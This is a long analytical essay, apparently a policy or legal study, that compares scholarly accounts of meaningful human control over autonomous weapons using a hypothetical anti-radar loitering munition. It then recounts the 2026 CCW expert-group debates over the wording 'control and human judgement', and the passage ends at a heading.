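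Horowitz and Scharre set a standard that is easier to meet. In their Just Security article, they derive three components of meaningful human control from the way armed forces use weapons today:

- Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
- They have enough information to ensure that their action is lawful, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the context.
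- Proper design, testing and training give them effective control over the weapon's use.

Horowitz and Scharre use the example of a fighter pilot who has seconds to decide whether to fire at an aircraft too far away to see. The pilot relies entirely on sensors and computers for information, and computers then guide the missile. They think this pilot has meaningful human control, so relying on machines does not in itself rule it out.

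The commander in the radar case made a conscious decision, and she had training and a tested weapon. Whether she had enough information is debatable. She knew how the munition worked and how often it erred, but not which radar it would attack. If knowing the class of target and the size of the risk is enough, she passes. If she had never seen the trial report, she would clearly fail. The comparison with the pilot gives her case limited support, because the pilot chose one particular aircraft.

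None of the three components expressly requires that anyone be able to stop the munition after launch, but Roff and Moyes do include this. They argue that people have more control over a technology if it is predictable, reliable and transparent, and if its users have accurate information about the technology, the context and the outcome they want. People must also act in time and be able to intervene in time, and someone must be accountable to a certain standard.

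Roff and Moyes say that timely intervention may mean anything from picoseconds to days, depending on the technology and the harm it could cause, and that it may come from another system or process instead of a person. An automatic lock that kept the munition from diving near the runway could therefore count as timely intervention, but the munition in this case has no such lock. Roff and Moyes also say that a person must start the technology while the contextual information is still relevant. The commander's information was current at launch, but two hours later the battery may have moved next to a school.

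The launch probably does not meet this account's requirements, because it does not allow timely intervention. The judgment is uncertain because Roff and Moyes require a "sufficient" amount of each element and concede that it may be difficult to specify how much is sufficient. A reviewer could therefore argue that an unusually reliable seeker makes up for the missing link.

### Control before launch and after the attack

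Roff and Moyes divide control into three layers because the commander who uses a weapon did not build its seeker or compile its target library. Before hostilities, people exercise control through design, development, acquisition and training. During hostilities, a commander uses the resulting technology and guidance at a specific place and time. Afterwards, institutions establish who was responsible and impose sanctions.

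In the radar case, engineers could have removed the ambiguous signature before the war, or the army could have forbidden the munition's use near airports. After a mistaken strike, investigators could ask who approved the library as well as who ordered the launch. Trabucco objects that such accountability comes after the event and has no effect on how the weapon performs. Roff and Moyes reply, in effect, that people who expect to face consequences will behave differently beforehand.

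Roff and Moyes hold that the other layers, however well they work, cannot replace control over the attack itself. That control must exist at the tactical level, so a general's campaign plan cannot provide it. They also hold that a weapon must not move from one attack to another without a human order. A munition with several warheads could do this, unlike one with a single warhead. Applying the rule to it would depend on where one attack ends and the next begins, which is unsettled.

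Trabucco gives the earlier stages more weight. She divides a weapon's life into design and development, operational planning, and tactical planning and engagement. She thinks planning receives too little attention, and in the radar case she would want to examine the decision to use this kind of munition in a district with an airport. But she declines to say that human control exists at any one stage, or that all the stages together amount to it. Reviewers can therefore use her account to decide what to examine, but not to determine whether there was human control.

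*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a 2020 report by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC, sorts practical measures for human control into three kinds. Controls on the weapon's parameters of use limit its targets, area and duration of operation, or add fail-safe mechanisms. Controls on the environment keep civilians and civilian objects away from the weapon, for example through exclusion zones and warnings. Controls through human–machine interaction let people supervise the weapon and intervene.

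The commander has limited the type of target, the area and the time. She has not limited the risks in the environment, although she could have waited until the airport had closed for the night and its radar was off. She cannot interact with the munition in flight. The report calls for a combination of measures suited to the context but gives no general formula for how far a short flight makes up for a missing data link. It is a useful checklist, but a reviewer who has completed it must still decide whether the measures are sufficient.

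In *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, Kwik (2022) added an explanation of how the parts of control depend on one another. He looked for common ground in existing proposals and identified both the elements of control and the links between them. For example, he used the statement that controlling the context and understanding the weapon and its environment all make the weapon's use more predictable.

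Kwik divides human control into five elements: awareness, weaponeering (matching a weapon and its settings to a target), context control, predictability and accountability. Awareness informs weaponeering and context control. Awareness and context control together make prediction possible, and the other four elements lead to accountability.

These links help to locate the fault in the radar case. The commander knew about the airport and the seeker's weakness. She could have required a closer match before the munition attacked, or excluded the airport from its search area, but she did neither. The fault was therefore a failure to apply her awareness to the two elements it should inform. If the manufacturer had concealed the trial results, the failure would have started in awareness and affected other elements. She would have had no reason to change the settings, her prediction would have been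 wrong, and a court would have found it harder to hold her responsible.

Kwik's framework is more useful for diagnosing such failures than for judging how serious they are. In *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, Calvert (2025) also criticises the framework for concentrating on the operator when many other people influence the weapon. Here they include the engineers who compiled the library.

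### Whether the weapon responds to the right reasons

A commander may understand a weapon thoroughly and still be unable to make it respond to something important. Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, consider this problem with the help of philosophical work on free will. They set two conditions, and both are necessary:

- **Tracking.** The system can respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment.
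- **Tracing.** Someone can always trace the outcome of the system's operations back to at least one person in the chain of design and operation.

Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven base their account on "guidance control". In the free-will debate, people have guidance control over an action if it comes from their own way of deciding and that way of deciding responds to reasons. They can have it even if they could not have acted otherwise. Applied to machines, this suggests that people can control a system without steering it, provided that the system responds to the right reasons and they can rightly take responsibility for what it does.

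According to Calvert, tracing requires the person at the end of the chain to have the knowledge and ability to act, to understand what the system can and cannot do, and to understand that others may hold them morally responsible for its behaviour. The commander seems to meet these conditions, at least until launch.

Tracking is harder to satisfy, because the munition can fail it even when its seeker works perfectly. The munition ignores the airport radar on 199 passes out of 200, which could be described as responding to the right facts with an occasional error. But if the battery parked a genuine military radar in the courtyard of a hospital, the commander would have a strong moral reason to wait, while the munition would register only the radar's signal and dive. A programmed exclusion zone can make it respond to places that somebody thought of in advance, but not to this one.

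On the most natural reading, the launch meets the tracing condition but fails the tracking condition. A trained and accountable officer made an informed decision, which largely satisfies Horowitz and Scharre's account, but she still lacked meaningful control because the munition could not respond to a reason that mattered.

This account depends heavily on the meaning of "reasons". A commander who cared nothing for civilians might be content with a munition that ignored hospitals. Her indifference presumably does not count, because the condition refers to *moral* reasons, but reviewers would then need an agreed list of the reasons that do, which they could take from IHL. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, also argues that current work in this tradition contains an ambiguity, and tries to resolve it so that designers can use the framework.

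Calvert has made the most general attempt to turn tracking and tracing into a procedure. He reviewed work on human control in defence, automated driving and healthcare, compared it with five related concepts and consulted six experts about which concepts to include. He then derived nine principles, which include tracking, tracing, redundancy and the involvement of many stakeholders. His procedure for applying them has five parts:

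1. Identify the parts of the system and how close each is to its operation.
2. Identify the people and machines that control it directly, and how they learn from experience.
3. Identify those who influence it from further away, such as designers and regulators, and how they can change it.
4. Check the chain of control, including each person's knowledge and ability and any back-up.
5. Check whether the system acts in line with human reasons and intentions.

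In the radar case, the commander and the munition are close to the operation, while the engineers, trainers and defence ministry are further away. The procedure would quickly show that the system has no back-up to catch a false match. It would also raise the question of why the trial results did not lead anyone to correct the library. These findings would help an army improve the weapon, but they do not establish whether this launch was acceptable. Calvert acknowledges that tracking is difficult to capture in his framework, and that the human reasons have to be defined and validated for each system.

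### Levels of control and a strict default

Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), in *Filling the Empty Box*, give the most definite verdict. They begin with three ethical and legal objections to autonomous weapons and derive a role for the human operator from each:

- As a fail-safe, the operator prevents a malfunction from leading to an attack on civilians or to excessive harm.
- As a focus of accountability, the operator makes it possible to assign criminal responsibility if the weapon breaks the law.
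- As a moral agent, the operator ensures that a person takes the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property.

They think that no single arrangement secures these roles sensibly for every weapon. They therefore adapt a scale from the roboticist Noel Sharkey, which runs from most to least human control:

- **L1:** A person selects and engages targets and initiates any attack.
- **L2:** A program suggests targets and a person chooses which to attack.
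- **L3:** A program selects targets and a person must approve them before the attack.
- **L4:** A program selects and engages targets while a person supervises and can abort.
- **L5:** A program selects and attacks targets on the basis of the mission set at activation, and nobody takes any further part.

L1 or L2 is the default. States may use a lower level of human control only under an internationally agreed exception, written as an "if–then" rule about the mission, the place and the weapon's capabilities. For example, L4 may be enough for a weapon that only defends against incoming rockets and operates in a sufficiently structured setting. L3 may be enough for a planned strike on a known target, because the operator only has to confirm that nothing relevant has changed.

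The anti-radar munition operates at L5, and none of the exceptions Amoroso and Tamburrini suggest fits it. A data link with an abort button would move it to L4, which they would allow only for defensive weapons. Requiring the commander to approve each strike would move it to L3. That would still not be enough, because the munition looks for targets of opportunity in a district with civilians, and Amoroso and Tamburrini treat loitering as a strong reason for L1 or L2. To comply, the munition would have to report the radars it found and let the commander choose one.

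They explain their distrust of loitering in a longer 2021 article, *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, using a definition by the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich. A commander controls whether an outcome occurs if she can give an order such that the outcome occurs in all relevantly similar situations if she gives it, and in none of them if she does not.

The commander in the radar case cannot meet this definition if the outcome is the destruction of a military radar, because in some similar situations the munition hits the airport. She might meet it if the outcome is a 94 per cent chance of sparing the airport, since Himmelreich accepts that a commander may control only probabilities. But she must then be confident that the district still resembles the one she assumed when she calculated the risk. Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that this confidence declines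 in a changing environment. They note that the Harpy NG version can loiter for up to nine hours and that an enemy might move radars close to schools or hospitals.

They accept that a commander may keep control even at what looks like L5 if she confines the weapon to so small a space and time that its choices are reliably traceable to her. A salvo of missiles that divides a specific line of tanks among its members counts as L1, because she has chosen the line. They regard the British Brimstone missile, when it searches a designated "kill box", as a borderline case that should not become an exception. An earlier version of Brimstone that worked only in this mode was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so the Royal Air Force had it modified to let people select targets by laser. This shows that one air force found the mode unacceptable in one campaign, but it is not a general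 legal judgement.

The scale's great advantage is that two teams of reviewers who read a weapon's procedures will usually assign it the same level. However, the levels describe who does what, and not much about how well they do it. At L2, a hurried operator could choose from a machine's list without thinking. Amoroso and Tamburrini respond by requiring training and machines that can explain their suggestions, although they admit that the more advanced learning systems cannot yet explain them adequately.

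The default would also reverse the effect of the CCW's consensus rule, because blocking an exception would keep everyone bound by the default. States that own loitering munitions would foresee this and have good reason to block the default itself. Amoroso and Tamburrini hope that the prospect of exceptions for systems such as Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down rockets, will reduce opposition.

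The ICRC's 2021 position, as Amoroso and Tamburrini describe it, has no comparable default. It would prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and permit others under constraints that include human supervision and a power of veto. The munition attacks equipment, so it would not be banned for targeting people, but without a link it does not meet the supervision requirement. An abort button might bring it within the ICRC's position but would not satisfy Amoroso and Tamburrini.

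### Command instead of control

Some military researchers think these accounts are misguided. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, points out that nobody can follow very fast machines, very slow ones or a large swarm in real time. She borrows the idea of advance care directives from medicine, in which patients set out the treatment they want if they later become unable to decide. Commanders could similarly write an "advance control directive" that authorises what an autonomous system may do in future circumstances. They would prepare by working with the system in trials and simulations, which could slow down its fast decisions and speed up its slow ones.

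A directive could specify what the anti-radar munition should do about an ambiguous signal near the runway. The commander would then have to consider the problem before launch, without time pressure. But Devitt proposes a method for writing directives and deliberately sets no legal limits on their contents, so a directive that allowed a 6 per cent risk to the airport would have the same form as one that prohibited it.

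Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, use the same phrase for a different proposal, which they want to replace meaningful human control. They base it on mission command, in which a superior states an operation's purpose, desired outcome and limits, and lets subordinates decide how to carry it out. A machine would likewise receive delegated authority within the commander's intent. They argue that control conflicts with autonomy, slows decisions and depends on radio links that an enemy can jam.

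Some writers define meaningful human control as direct oversight of a system with the ability to intervene. This is narrower than several of the accounts they would replace. Horowitz and Scharre do not list intervention after launch among their components, and Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven do not require anyone to steer the system. The objection that jamming can cut the communication link is strong against a rule that always requires a live link, but much weaker against the other accounts.

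Hepworth and colleagues use the worked example of a robotic vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander orders it to notify him with a recommendation if a deviation from its route adds more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7 per cent. The vehicle reports this, but the message fails to get through, and the vehicle takes the detour anyway. The commander later approves. Hepworth and colleagues treat the episode as a success for mission command.

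Hepworth and colleagues' account needs a rule about which limits a machine may never relax. Letting an ambulance relax a limit is easy to accept, but a weapon is a harder case. Suppose the commander orders a more advanced anti-radar munition to report back before it attacks anything near the airport, and jamming blocks the report. If the munition may relax that limit to protect the helicopters, the airport loses its protection just when nobody can intervene. Hepworth and colleagues call for ethical guardrails and do not work through a strike, so they may not intend this.

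The proposal changes little for the munition in the original case, which compares signals and does not understand anyone's intent. The commander can express her intent only through the munition's library, area and time limit, which are forms of indirect control. Hepworth and colleagues themselves reproduce an assessment that mutual trust does not apply to machines, and that shared understanding and commander's intent apply only in part.

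### The verdicts compared

| Account | What it requires | Verdict on the launch | Where it gives none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Scharre | Informed decision, sufficient information, tested weapon and trained operators | Probably enough control | How much information is sufficient |
| Roff and Moyes | Predictable technology, accurate information, timely intervention, accountability | Probably too little, because nobody and nothing can intervene | How much of each element is sufficient |
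| SIPRI and ICRC (2020) | A suitable mix of limits on the weapon, the environment and human–machine interaction | None; two kinds of measure are missing | Which mix is enough |
| Kwik | Five linked elements, from awareness to accountability | None; the commander did not act on what she knew | How serious a failure must be |
| Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven | Tracking and tracing | Too little: tracing holds, tracking fails | Whose reasons count, and how reliably the weapon must respond |
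| Calvert | Analysis of everyone who influences the system, with tracking, tracing and back-up | None; the system has no back-up | When control is sufficient |
| Amoroso and Tamburrini | L1 or L2 unless states agree an exception | Too little: the munition operates at L5 | How tight a limit on space and time must be |
| Devitt | An informed directive written in advance | None; no directive exists | What a directive may permit |
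| Hepworth and colleagues | Delegation within the commander's intent | Acceptable if the settings express her intent | Which limits the machine may never relax |

Small changes to the case affect these verdicts differently. A camera and a reliable data link would probably satisfy Roff and Moyes. They would also help with tracking, because the commander could see the hospital and, if she had time, stop the attack. They would not satisfy Amoroso and Tamburrini. Excluding the airport from the search area would fix the fault found with Kwik's framework, but the munition still could not respond to the hospital.

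### What the accounts share and what a drafter must choose

All of these authors want people to understand the weapon and the circumstances of its use, and to prepare before relying on it. They also want a human, not the machine, to be answerable for the result. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they borrow from one another. Kwik built his framework from earlier proposals, and Calvert drew on Kwik, on Amoroso and Tamburrini, and on Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven.

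The accounts do not fully agree even on predictability. Roff and Moyes put it first, whereas Hepworth and colleagues accept that people may be unable to predict a machine's actions and would instead use constraints to shape its decisions.

A treaty drafter would first have to decide whether a person must choose each target or may choose a class of targets and let the weapon select targets within it. This is the most important question in the radar case. If choosing a class is enough, the drafter must then decide whether someone has to be able to stop the weapon after launch, and whether an automatic lock can replace that person.

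The text would also have to specify whose control counts. A rule about the tactical commander is simple to apply but may overlook the engineers who left an ambiguous signature in the library. Extending the rule to the whole organisation would include them, but it could be satisfied when everyone contributed something and nobody controlled the attack.

No account establishes whether a 6 per cent chance of hitting the airport is too high. The drafter could set a threshold, list the factors reviewers must weigh, or expressly leave the matter to existing law on precautions and proportionality.

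Finally, the drafter has to decide what happens when the text does not mention a weapon or use. Under Amoroso and Tamburrini's default, a state would need the others' agreement before it could launch the munition without choosing the radar. Without such a default, objecting states would have to negotiate a restriction, and under the CCW's rules the state that owned the munition could refuse.

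## Human judgement and human control: what must be controlled, by whom and when

Published accounts of human control disagree partly because they are about different kinds of control. A person might control how a weapon operates, whether an attack goes ahead, or how the attack affects people and objects, and can have one of these kinds of control without the others. In September 2026, delegations in Geneva spent days arguing over what a text on autonomous weapons should require.

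### The weapon, the decision and the effects

A gun crew shelling a bridge cannot steer or recall a shell after firing it. The crew can still have good control over the effects, because it chose the aim point, the charge and the fuse and checked that nobody was crossing. A drone pilot who steers a missile by video into a house controls the missile until it hits, but she may have little control over the effects if she does not know who is in the cellar. In both cases, a commander elsewhere may have decided to attack.

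Some advocates of human control have emphasised the weapon's functions, while others have emphasised the human decision to use force. Article 36, in a paper on evaluating human control, worried about losing control over the weapon's "critical functions of identifying, selecting and applying force to targets". Human Rights Watch wrote in 2016 that meaningful human control guarantees that human perception and judgement inform the decision to use lethal force in a specific instance.

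According to the United Nations transcript of 1 September 2026, the ICRC told the expert group that IHL requires humans to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon system itself. The ICRC derived this from existing rules, which require people who use weapons to be able to "anticipate, direct and limit" their effects.

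The three verbs correspond roughly to the rules on attacks. A commander who cannot anticipate the civilian harm cannot weigh it against the military advantage, as the rule of proportionality requires. If she cannot direct the weapon at a military objective, she cannot comply with the rule of distinction. If nobody can limit the effects as IHL requires, the attack is indiscriminate. Paragraph 32 of the July 2026 draft of the expert group's final report turned this into a prohibition on using autonomous weapons whose effects in attack nobody can anticipate and limit as IHL requires. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to keep the prohibition.

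None of these rules requires anyone to steer or watch a weapon continuously. If they did, the gun crew would break the law whenever it fired. Controlling the effects of an attack can still require control over the weapon, because in some attacks the harm can be limited only by redirecting the weapon or calling it off. Whether it does depends on the weapon, the place and how long the weapon operates.

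But good effects are not enough. If a machine reliably avoided civilians but nobody considered whether the attack was justified, the harm might be acceptable, yet no person would have made the judgement that proportionality requires. PACE, the parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe, holds that people base such judgements on values and their interpretation of the situation rather than on numbers, and that a minimum of human control is therefore indispensable. The ICRC's formula is compatible with this view, since it requires *humans* to control the effects. The ICRC also classed a person's legal assessment as judgement and limits on the weapon's operation as control.

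### From "meaningful human control" to "control and human judgement"

The wording of the text changed several times before September 2026. On 1 September, Belgium recalled that many delegations, including its own, had originally wanted "meaningful human control", and that "human judgement and control" was already a compromise. The chair's drafts had for some time used "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The term "context-appropriate" allowed the amount and form of control to vary with the situation.

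Delegations did not agree on the meaning of the longer phrase either. In 2025 the chair submitted a background paper on it, and a group of states including Bulgaria, Denmark and Finland submitted another on the "human element". Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, archives both papers in *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025). The Group of Governmental Experts was still debating the phrase at its second session that year, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* recounts that the United States consistently opposed both the longer phrase and "meaningful human control".

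UNODA (2026) lists the drafts from the final months. The draft final report of 7 July no longer had the adjective in its main provision, paragraph 36, which called for "human judgement and control". The chair's additional suggestions, which the group debated on 1 September, reversed the order in that paragraph to "control and human judgement". The provision became paragraph 35 in the revised draft of 3 September, and the numbering seems to have shifted again before adoption. This account of the debate relies on these drafts, mostly as delegates read them aloud, and on unofficial machine transcripts, not on the adopted paragraph in CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

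According to the United Nations transcript of 1 September, Israel supported the reversal because "human judgement and control", presented as a single concept, strongly suggests that people must keep control while the system operates. Israel said that people can exercise judgement through a system's design, its operating limits, the planning of the mission and the decision to activate it, none of which implies continuous supervision.

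The United Kingdom had a different reason. It thought the new order better described how states control their armed forces and the equipment those forces use. Portugal had said that morning that control must be inherently human. The British delegation answered that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls that compliance with IHL may require. A software lock that keeps a weapon inside its assigned area, for example, would be a non-human control. For the United Kingdom, it is critical that human judgement implements the law.

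Norway was very sceptical of the reversal and called the July wording "already a major concession". It gave three reasons for keeping the focus on human control:

- It underlines that people should keep a central role in the use of force as machines take over more tasks.
- It reminds states that people must interpret the law and apply it to the facts, especially for distinction, proportionality and precautions.
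- It makes clear that people must be in a position to apply their judgements to the system, so that its operation and effects stay in line with what the chain of command intended.

Pakistan objected to attaching "human" only to "judgement", because someone might conclude that a machine could control itself. Control measures are human too, since people draw the boundaries of the area, limit the duration, set the target profile and keep the ability to switch the weapon off. Pakistan also wanted "judgement" to come first, because people judge what IHL requires and then use control to put that judgement into effect. Sri Lanka feared that reversing the order would reduce the human role to administrative oversight and make it harder to hold a commander criminally responsible.

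The order of the words "judgement" and "control" matters less than either side implied. Japan supported moving "control" to first place, even though it agreed that judgement comes before control. China wanted "judgement" first again, although it regards judgement as embedded in control and therefore treats control as central. Neither position would make sense if the order had a fixed legal meaning.

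The missing adjective, "human", is a better reason for concern. Human Rights Watch (2026) strongly recommended linking it to both nouns. The chair's draft did so indirectly, by stating in the next sentence that "human beings exercise such control directly or indirectly". Greece preferred the old order but accepted the new one on that basis. Pakistan still had some reason to worry. The same afternoon, Finland said that an autonomous weapon's "onboard intelligence and self-control" could abort an attack at any point of its authorised operation. If that counts as control, the draft relies heavily on the sentence about human beings to establish that control must be human.

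Norway, Canada and Bulgaria were prepared to accept the reversal if the rest of the package was acceptable. Much of the dispute therefore moved to the sentence about who exercises control and on what condition.

### Three versions of the condition

The chair's additional suggestions allowed people to exercise control directly or indirectly "provided they determine on the basis of the anticipated effects of the attack" that the use will comply with IHL. Somebody must therefore reach a conclusion about the attack beforehand. Delegations proposed a weaker and a stronger condition, so there were three versions of the duty:

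- **Outcome.** Israel would have required only that the use of the weapon "will comply with applicable IHL", however a state achieves this.
- **Determination.** The chair's draft required people to determine beforehand that it will comply.
- **Capacity.** Ireland and Norway wanted people to determine this and also to "retain the capacity to give effect" to their judgement while the weapon operates.

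Israel thought the chair's condition could be read as requiring a human determination for each specific use. In its view, IHL contains no such requirement, and the condition contradicted the idea of indirect control, which people may exercise through measures taken long before the use. It wanted the paragraph to focus on the legal outcome rather than the process of reaching it.

Whether an attack complies with IHL depends on what somebody expected and did, as well as on its results. An attack that kills many civilians may be lawful if the commander reasonably expected far fewer deaths. If she made no effort to verify the target, the attack may be unlawful even if no civilians die. The United Kingdom made a related point by citing Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, which requires judgements about expected effects and anticipated military advantage. Ukraine traced the idea of anticipated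 effects to the standard of the reasonable military commander, which the criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia developed.

Israel's version thus still depends on human judgement, but it does not specify who must judge or when. Israel could reply that IHL already settles this and that a new text should not add to it. It told the group that judgement and control are not a standalone rule of IHL, only possible means of supporting compliance. Denmark agreed that IHL contains no explicit rule on human judgement and control, but held that using an autonomous weapon always requires some human involvement to ensure compliance. Denmark's view seems right, because a duty can be unavoidable in practice even if no article states it.

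Other delegations thought the chair's condition was too weak. Pakistan read "provided" to mean that people satisfy the requirement simply by making the determination. A state could then meet its duty by predicting in good faith that the use will be lawful, whether or not it could constrain the weapon afterwards, and the determination would replace control instead of guiding it. The ICRC recognised its own idea of control over effects in the chair's sentence, but shared New Zealand's concern that people should put compliance into practice.

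Singapore defended the word "anticipated" in the chair's draft, arguing that IHL's standard is forward-looking and does not require perfect prediction. Canada would have added "reasonably". Both points are sensible and apply to all three versions, since even a commander who can recall a weapon has to act on what she expects.

### Seconds to react

Singapore objected mainly to the Irish wording that people should retain the capacity to act on their judgement "throughout the operation of the system". It thought this implied constant human control, which contradicts the notion of autonomy and is impossible in practice. It gave the example of an autonomous air-defence system facing threats that arrive within seconds, too quickly for a human to be likely to have the cognitive ability to intervene meaningfully.

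Suppose such a system guards a port for 12 hours and has 15 seconds to intercept a rocket after detecting it. Before switching it on, the commander considers what else flies in the sector, where debris would fall and how well the system distinguishes rockets from aircraft. She concludes that its use will be lawful.

Israel's version is satisfied if this conclusion is correct, and the chair's is satisfied because she reached it from the effects she anticipated. Singapore would say the system fails the Irish and Norwegian version because nobody can act on any judgement in those 15 seconds.

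Norway replied to Singapore the same afternoon that it did not read the wording as requiring constant direct control. If the law requires a person to make a judgement at some point, that person must be able to apply the result to the system at that point. When control is needed therefore depends on when the law requires a judgement, not on how fast the weapon works.

In the example, no new legal judgement is normally needed between detecting a rocket and destroying it. But if an airport reports that a medical flight will cross the sector in ten minutes, the commander has to reassess the use of the system. She then has ten minutes, rather than 15 seconds, to pause it or close part of the sector, and an ordinary off switch and a working telephone line would be enough to do so.

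Norway's reply does not help if an unexpected aircraft appears within range and the system reacts before anyone can look at a screen. In that case the commander can only exercise judgement earlier, when she decides whether to leave the system in automatic mode. If civilian aircraft often stray into the sector, leaving it in that mode may already be unlawful.

Norway's explanation is also clearer than the wording it defended. Singapore, Germany and Finland had concerns about the Irish text, and Finland said it could be read to mean that an operator must be able to intervene at any moment. Finland suggested deleting "throughout the operation of the system". Without that phrase, however, a state could argue that it gave effect to its judgement when it programmed the weapon, which would leave little difference between the Irish version and the chair's. Norway's own draft required the capacity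 through the operation of the system, including when changing circumstances call for reassessment. It would have met Singapore's objection more directly if it had also stated, as Norway did in the discussion, that people need the capacity only when the law requires a judgement.

### Hours of searching

Time affects a searching weapon differently. Suppose an army launches a munition to search 20 kilometres of road for armoured vehicles over four hours. Surveillance shows no civilians near the road at launch, and the commander concludes that the attack will be lawful. After 90 minutes, families fleeing a nearby town stop to camp beside the road, and a drone crew reports this to the commander. The munition recognises vehicles but not people, and it has two and a half hours left to search.

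Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires those conducting military operations to take constant care to spare civilians. Norway argued that this duty requires reassessment as circumstances change. It said the chair's draft was wrong to suggest that a determination before activation is enough, though Norway accepted that it sometimes is.

The commander meets the chair's condition. She based her determination on the effects she anticipated, and she did not anticipate the camp. She would fail it only if she should have expected the camp, for example because families had used the road every evening that week. The answer under Israel's version is less certain. If a strike now kills people in the camp, lawyers would have to decide whether "the use" means the launch, which was lawful on what she knew, or the whole four hours.

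Under the Irish and Norwegian version, it matters whether the commander can act on the drone crew's report. She can recall the munition or exclude that stretch of road only if it has a data link. Otherwise, she can see that the attack may have become unlawful but cannot stop it. The version would therefore have ruled out launching this munition for four hours where families were likely to move. It might still have allowed a 20-minute search, because she could reasonably have expected the road to stay empty for that long.

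Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) had raised the same problem in a working paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics and other experts. They criticised the Dutch "wider loop" approach, which locates meaningful human control in the commander's planning of an attack. They found it largely unhelpful for attacks on targets of opportunity, which nobody has identified at the planning stage. They considered it deeply problematic when the weapon operates among civilians, because no human restrains the weapon after deployment. The chair's condition has the same weakness when a long time passes between planning and attack.

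Pakistan distinguished care, which is a standard of conduct, from capacity, which is an ability to act. If the text requires only care and diligence, a commander who acted diligently has discharged her duty "whatever the system was capable of doing". The road case calls for both care and capacity. The commander with no data link can take great care, following the drone feed, warning the families over the radio and asking nearby troops to move them, and still be unable to stop the munition. A commander with a perfect data link can stop it, but she lacks care if nobody watches the screen.

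One can object that armies have always used weapons without this capacity. A cruise missile without a data link might fly for an hour towards a fixed building while families take shelter next door, and few lawyers would call its use unlawful for that reason alone. Finland similarly said that every weapon system has a point of no return, after which nobody can abort the attack. A duty to retain this capacity therefore cannot extend to the moment of impact.

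This objection limits the Irish and Norwegian version but does not defeat it. The people planning the missile strike can study one building and its surroundings at one expected time. The commander who launches the munition would have to predict conditions along 20 kilometres of road for four hours. Her forecast is worse, so she has more reason to keep the ability to correct it. But the difference is one of degree, and a very long missile flight towards a crowded district would raise much the same concern.

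The United States appreciated the concern of Ireland and others that a long time may pass between a human judgement and its effects. As a compromise, it suggested that the list include feasible ways of redirecting, pausing or calling off an engagement, and of monitoring the weapon and intervening when the IHL rules on attacks require it. The expert group had already agreed on similar language in 2019.

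How much the measure requires of a commander depends on when one assesses feasibility. Recalling a munition that has no link is not feasible after launch, so on a narrow reading the commander has done everything required. On a broader reading, she must consider before launch whether a munition with a link, or a shorter search, is available. The rule on precautions supports the broader reading, because it requires attackers to choose means and methods that spare civilians as far as feasible. If the American text included that choice, it would come close to what Norway wanted. Pakistan thought the gap was smaller than it appeared, since the United States had also proposed that people should "give effect to their judgments". The two still differed over what giving effect requires.

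### Direct control, indirect control and the life cycle

People can control a weapon directly while it operates, for example by aborting an attack, or indirectly through design, settings and limits they fix beforehand. By 1 September most delegations that spoke accepted that both can count as human control. Norway's draft, the strictest of the detailed texts read out that afternoon, stated that human judgement and control do not imply constant direct control.

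Sri Lanka disagreed because it regarded the word "indirect" as a legal loophole that allows machines to carry out attacks without real-time supervision and reduces human control to programming before the mission. It also found the line between direct and indirect control dangerously vague. Bangladesh and Nigeria accepted the distinction but did not want indirect control to become merely procedural or nominal.

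Canada offered a way to choose between them. It said people use their judgement to decide which measures are necessary, including how much control is required and whether it should be direct or indirect. The commander at the port might reasonably rely on settings during each interception and on an off switch between interceptions. On the road, settings alone would be a poor choice. Canada's account is useful because under it a commander must decide on the form of control and be able to justify that decision. Sri Lanka still had grounds for concern, because a state could cite the operational context whenever it wanted to lower the standard.

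Indirect control extends human control back to the weapon's design. It can address flaws that no commander can correct on the day of use, such as a munition's inability to distinguish a bus from an armoured vehicle. In its working paper, the ICRC called testing in realistic and variable conditions, together with adequate predictability and reliability, essential to making human control meaningful. The United Kingdom warned that focusing on one person at one moment would miss this category of control.

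But the more people share control, the harder it can be to establish who decided on a particular attack. Suppose engineers set the munition's recognition threshold in one year, a ministry approves it in the next, a brigade commander draws the search area and a lieutenant launches. All of them have exercised some control, yet the engineers and the ministry cannot have judged whether the attack on this road was proportionate, because they knew nothing about the road or the families. If a text requires only that "human beings" exercise control, a state could cite the engineers' and the ministry's work to claim compliance even when nobody judged the attack itself.

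Belgium found an example of this in subparagraph 38(c) of the chair's additional suggestions, which would have prevented a weapon's mission parameters from changing substantially unless "a human" executed or authorised the change. Belgium pointed out that an employee of the manufacturer, with no part in the operation, could meet this requirement by approving a change the weapon proposed. It wanted the text to specify a human operating the system.

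Israel wanted to remove the requirement for human involvement from the same subparagraph. It argued that lawful updates can be made within predefined legal and technical limits without anyone being involved at the time, and proposed prohibiting only changes that would violate IHL. This is easy to accept if the weapon changes its route to avoid a storm. But if it extends its search into a town, a person has to make a new judgement about the attack, and the engineers who set the limits cannot make it for them.

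To keep responsibility clear, the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security and Utrecht University proposed that "those who plan or decide upon an attack" must be able to anticipate the weapon's effects in the circumstances ruling at the time. The quoted phrase comes from existing IHL and identifies people with specific legal duties. The United States observed that those able to limit a weapon's effects may not be those responsible for using it. The two points are compatible, because many people can contribute to control while the judgement about a particular attack stays with those who plan or decide on it.

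### What states accepted in September

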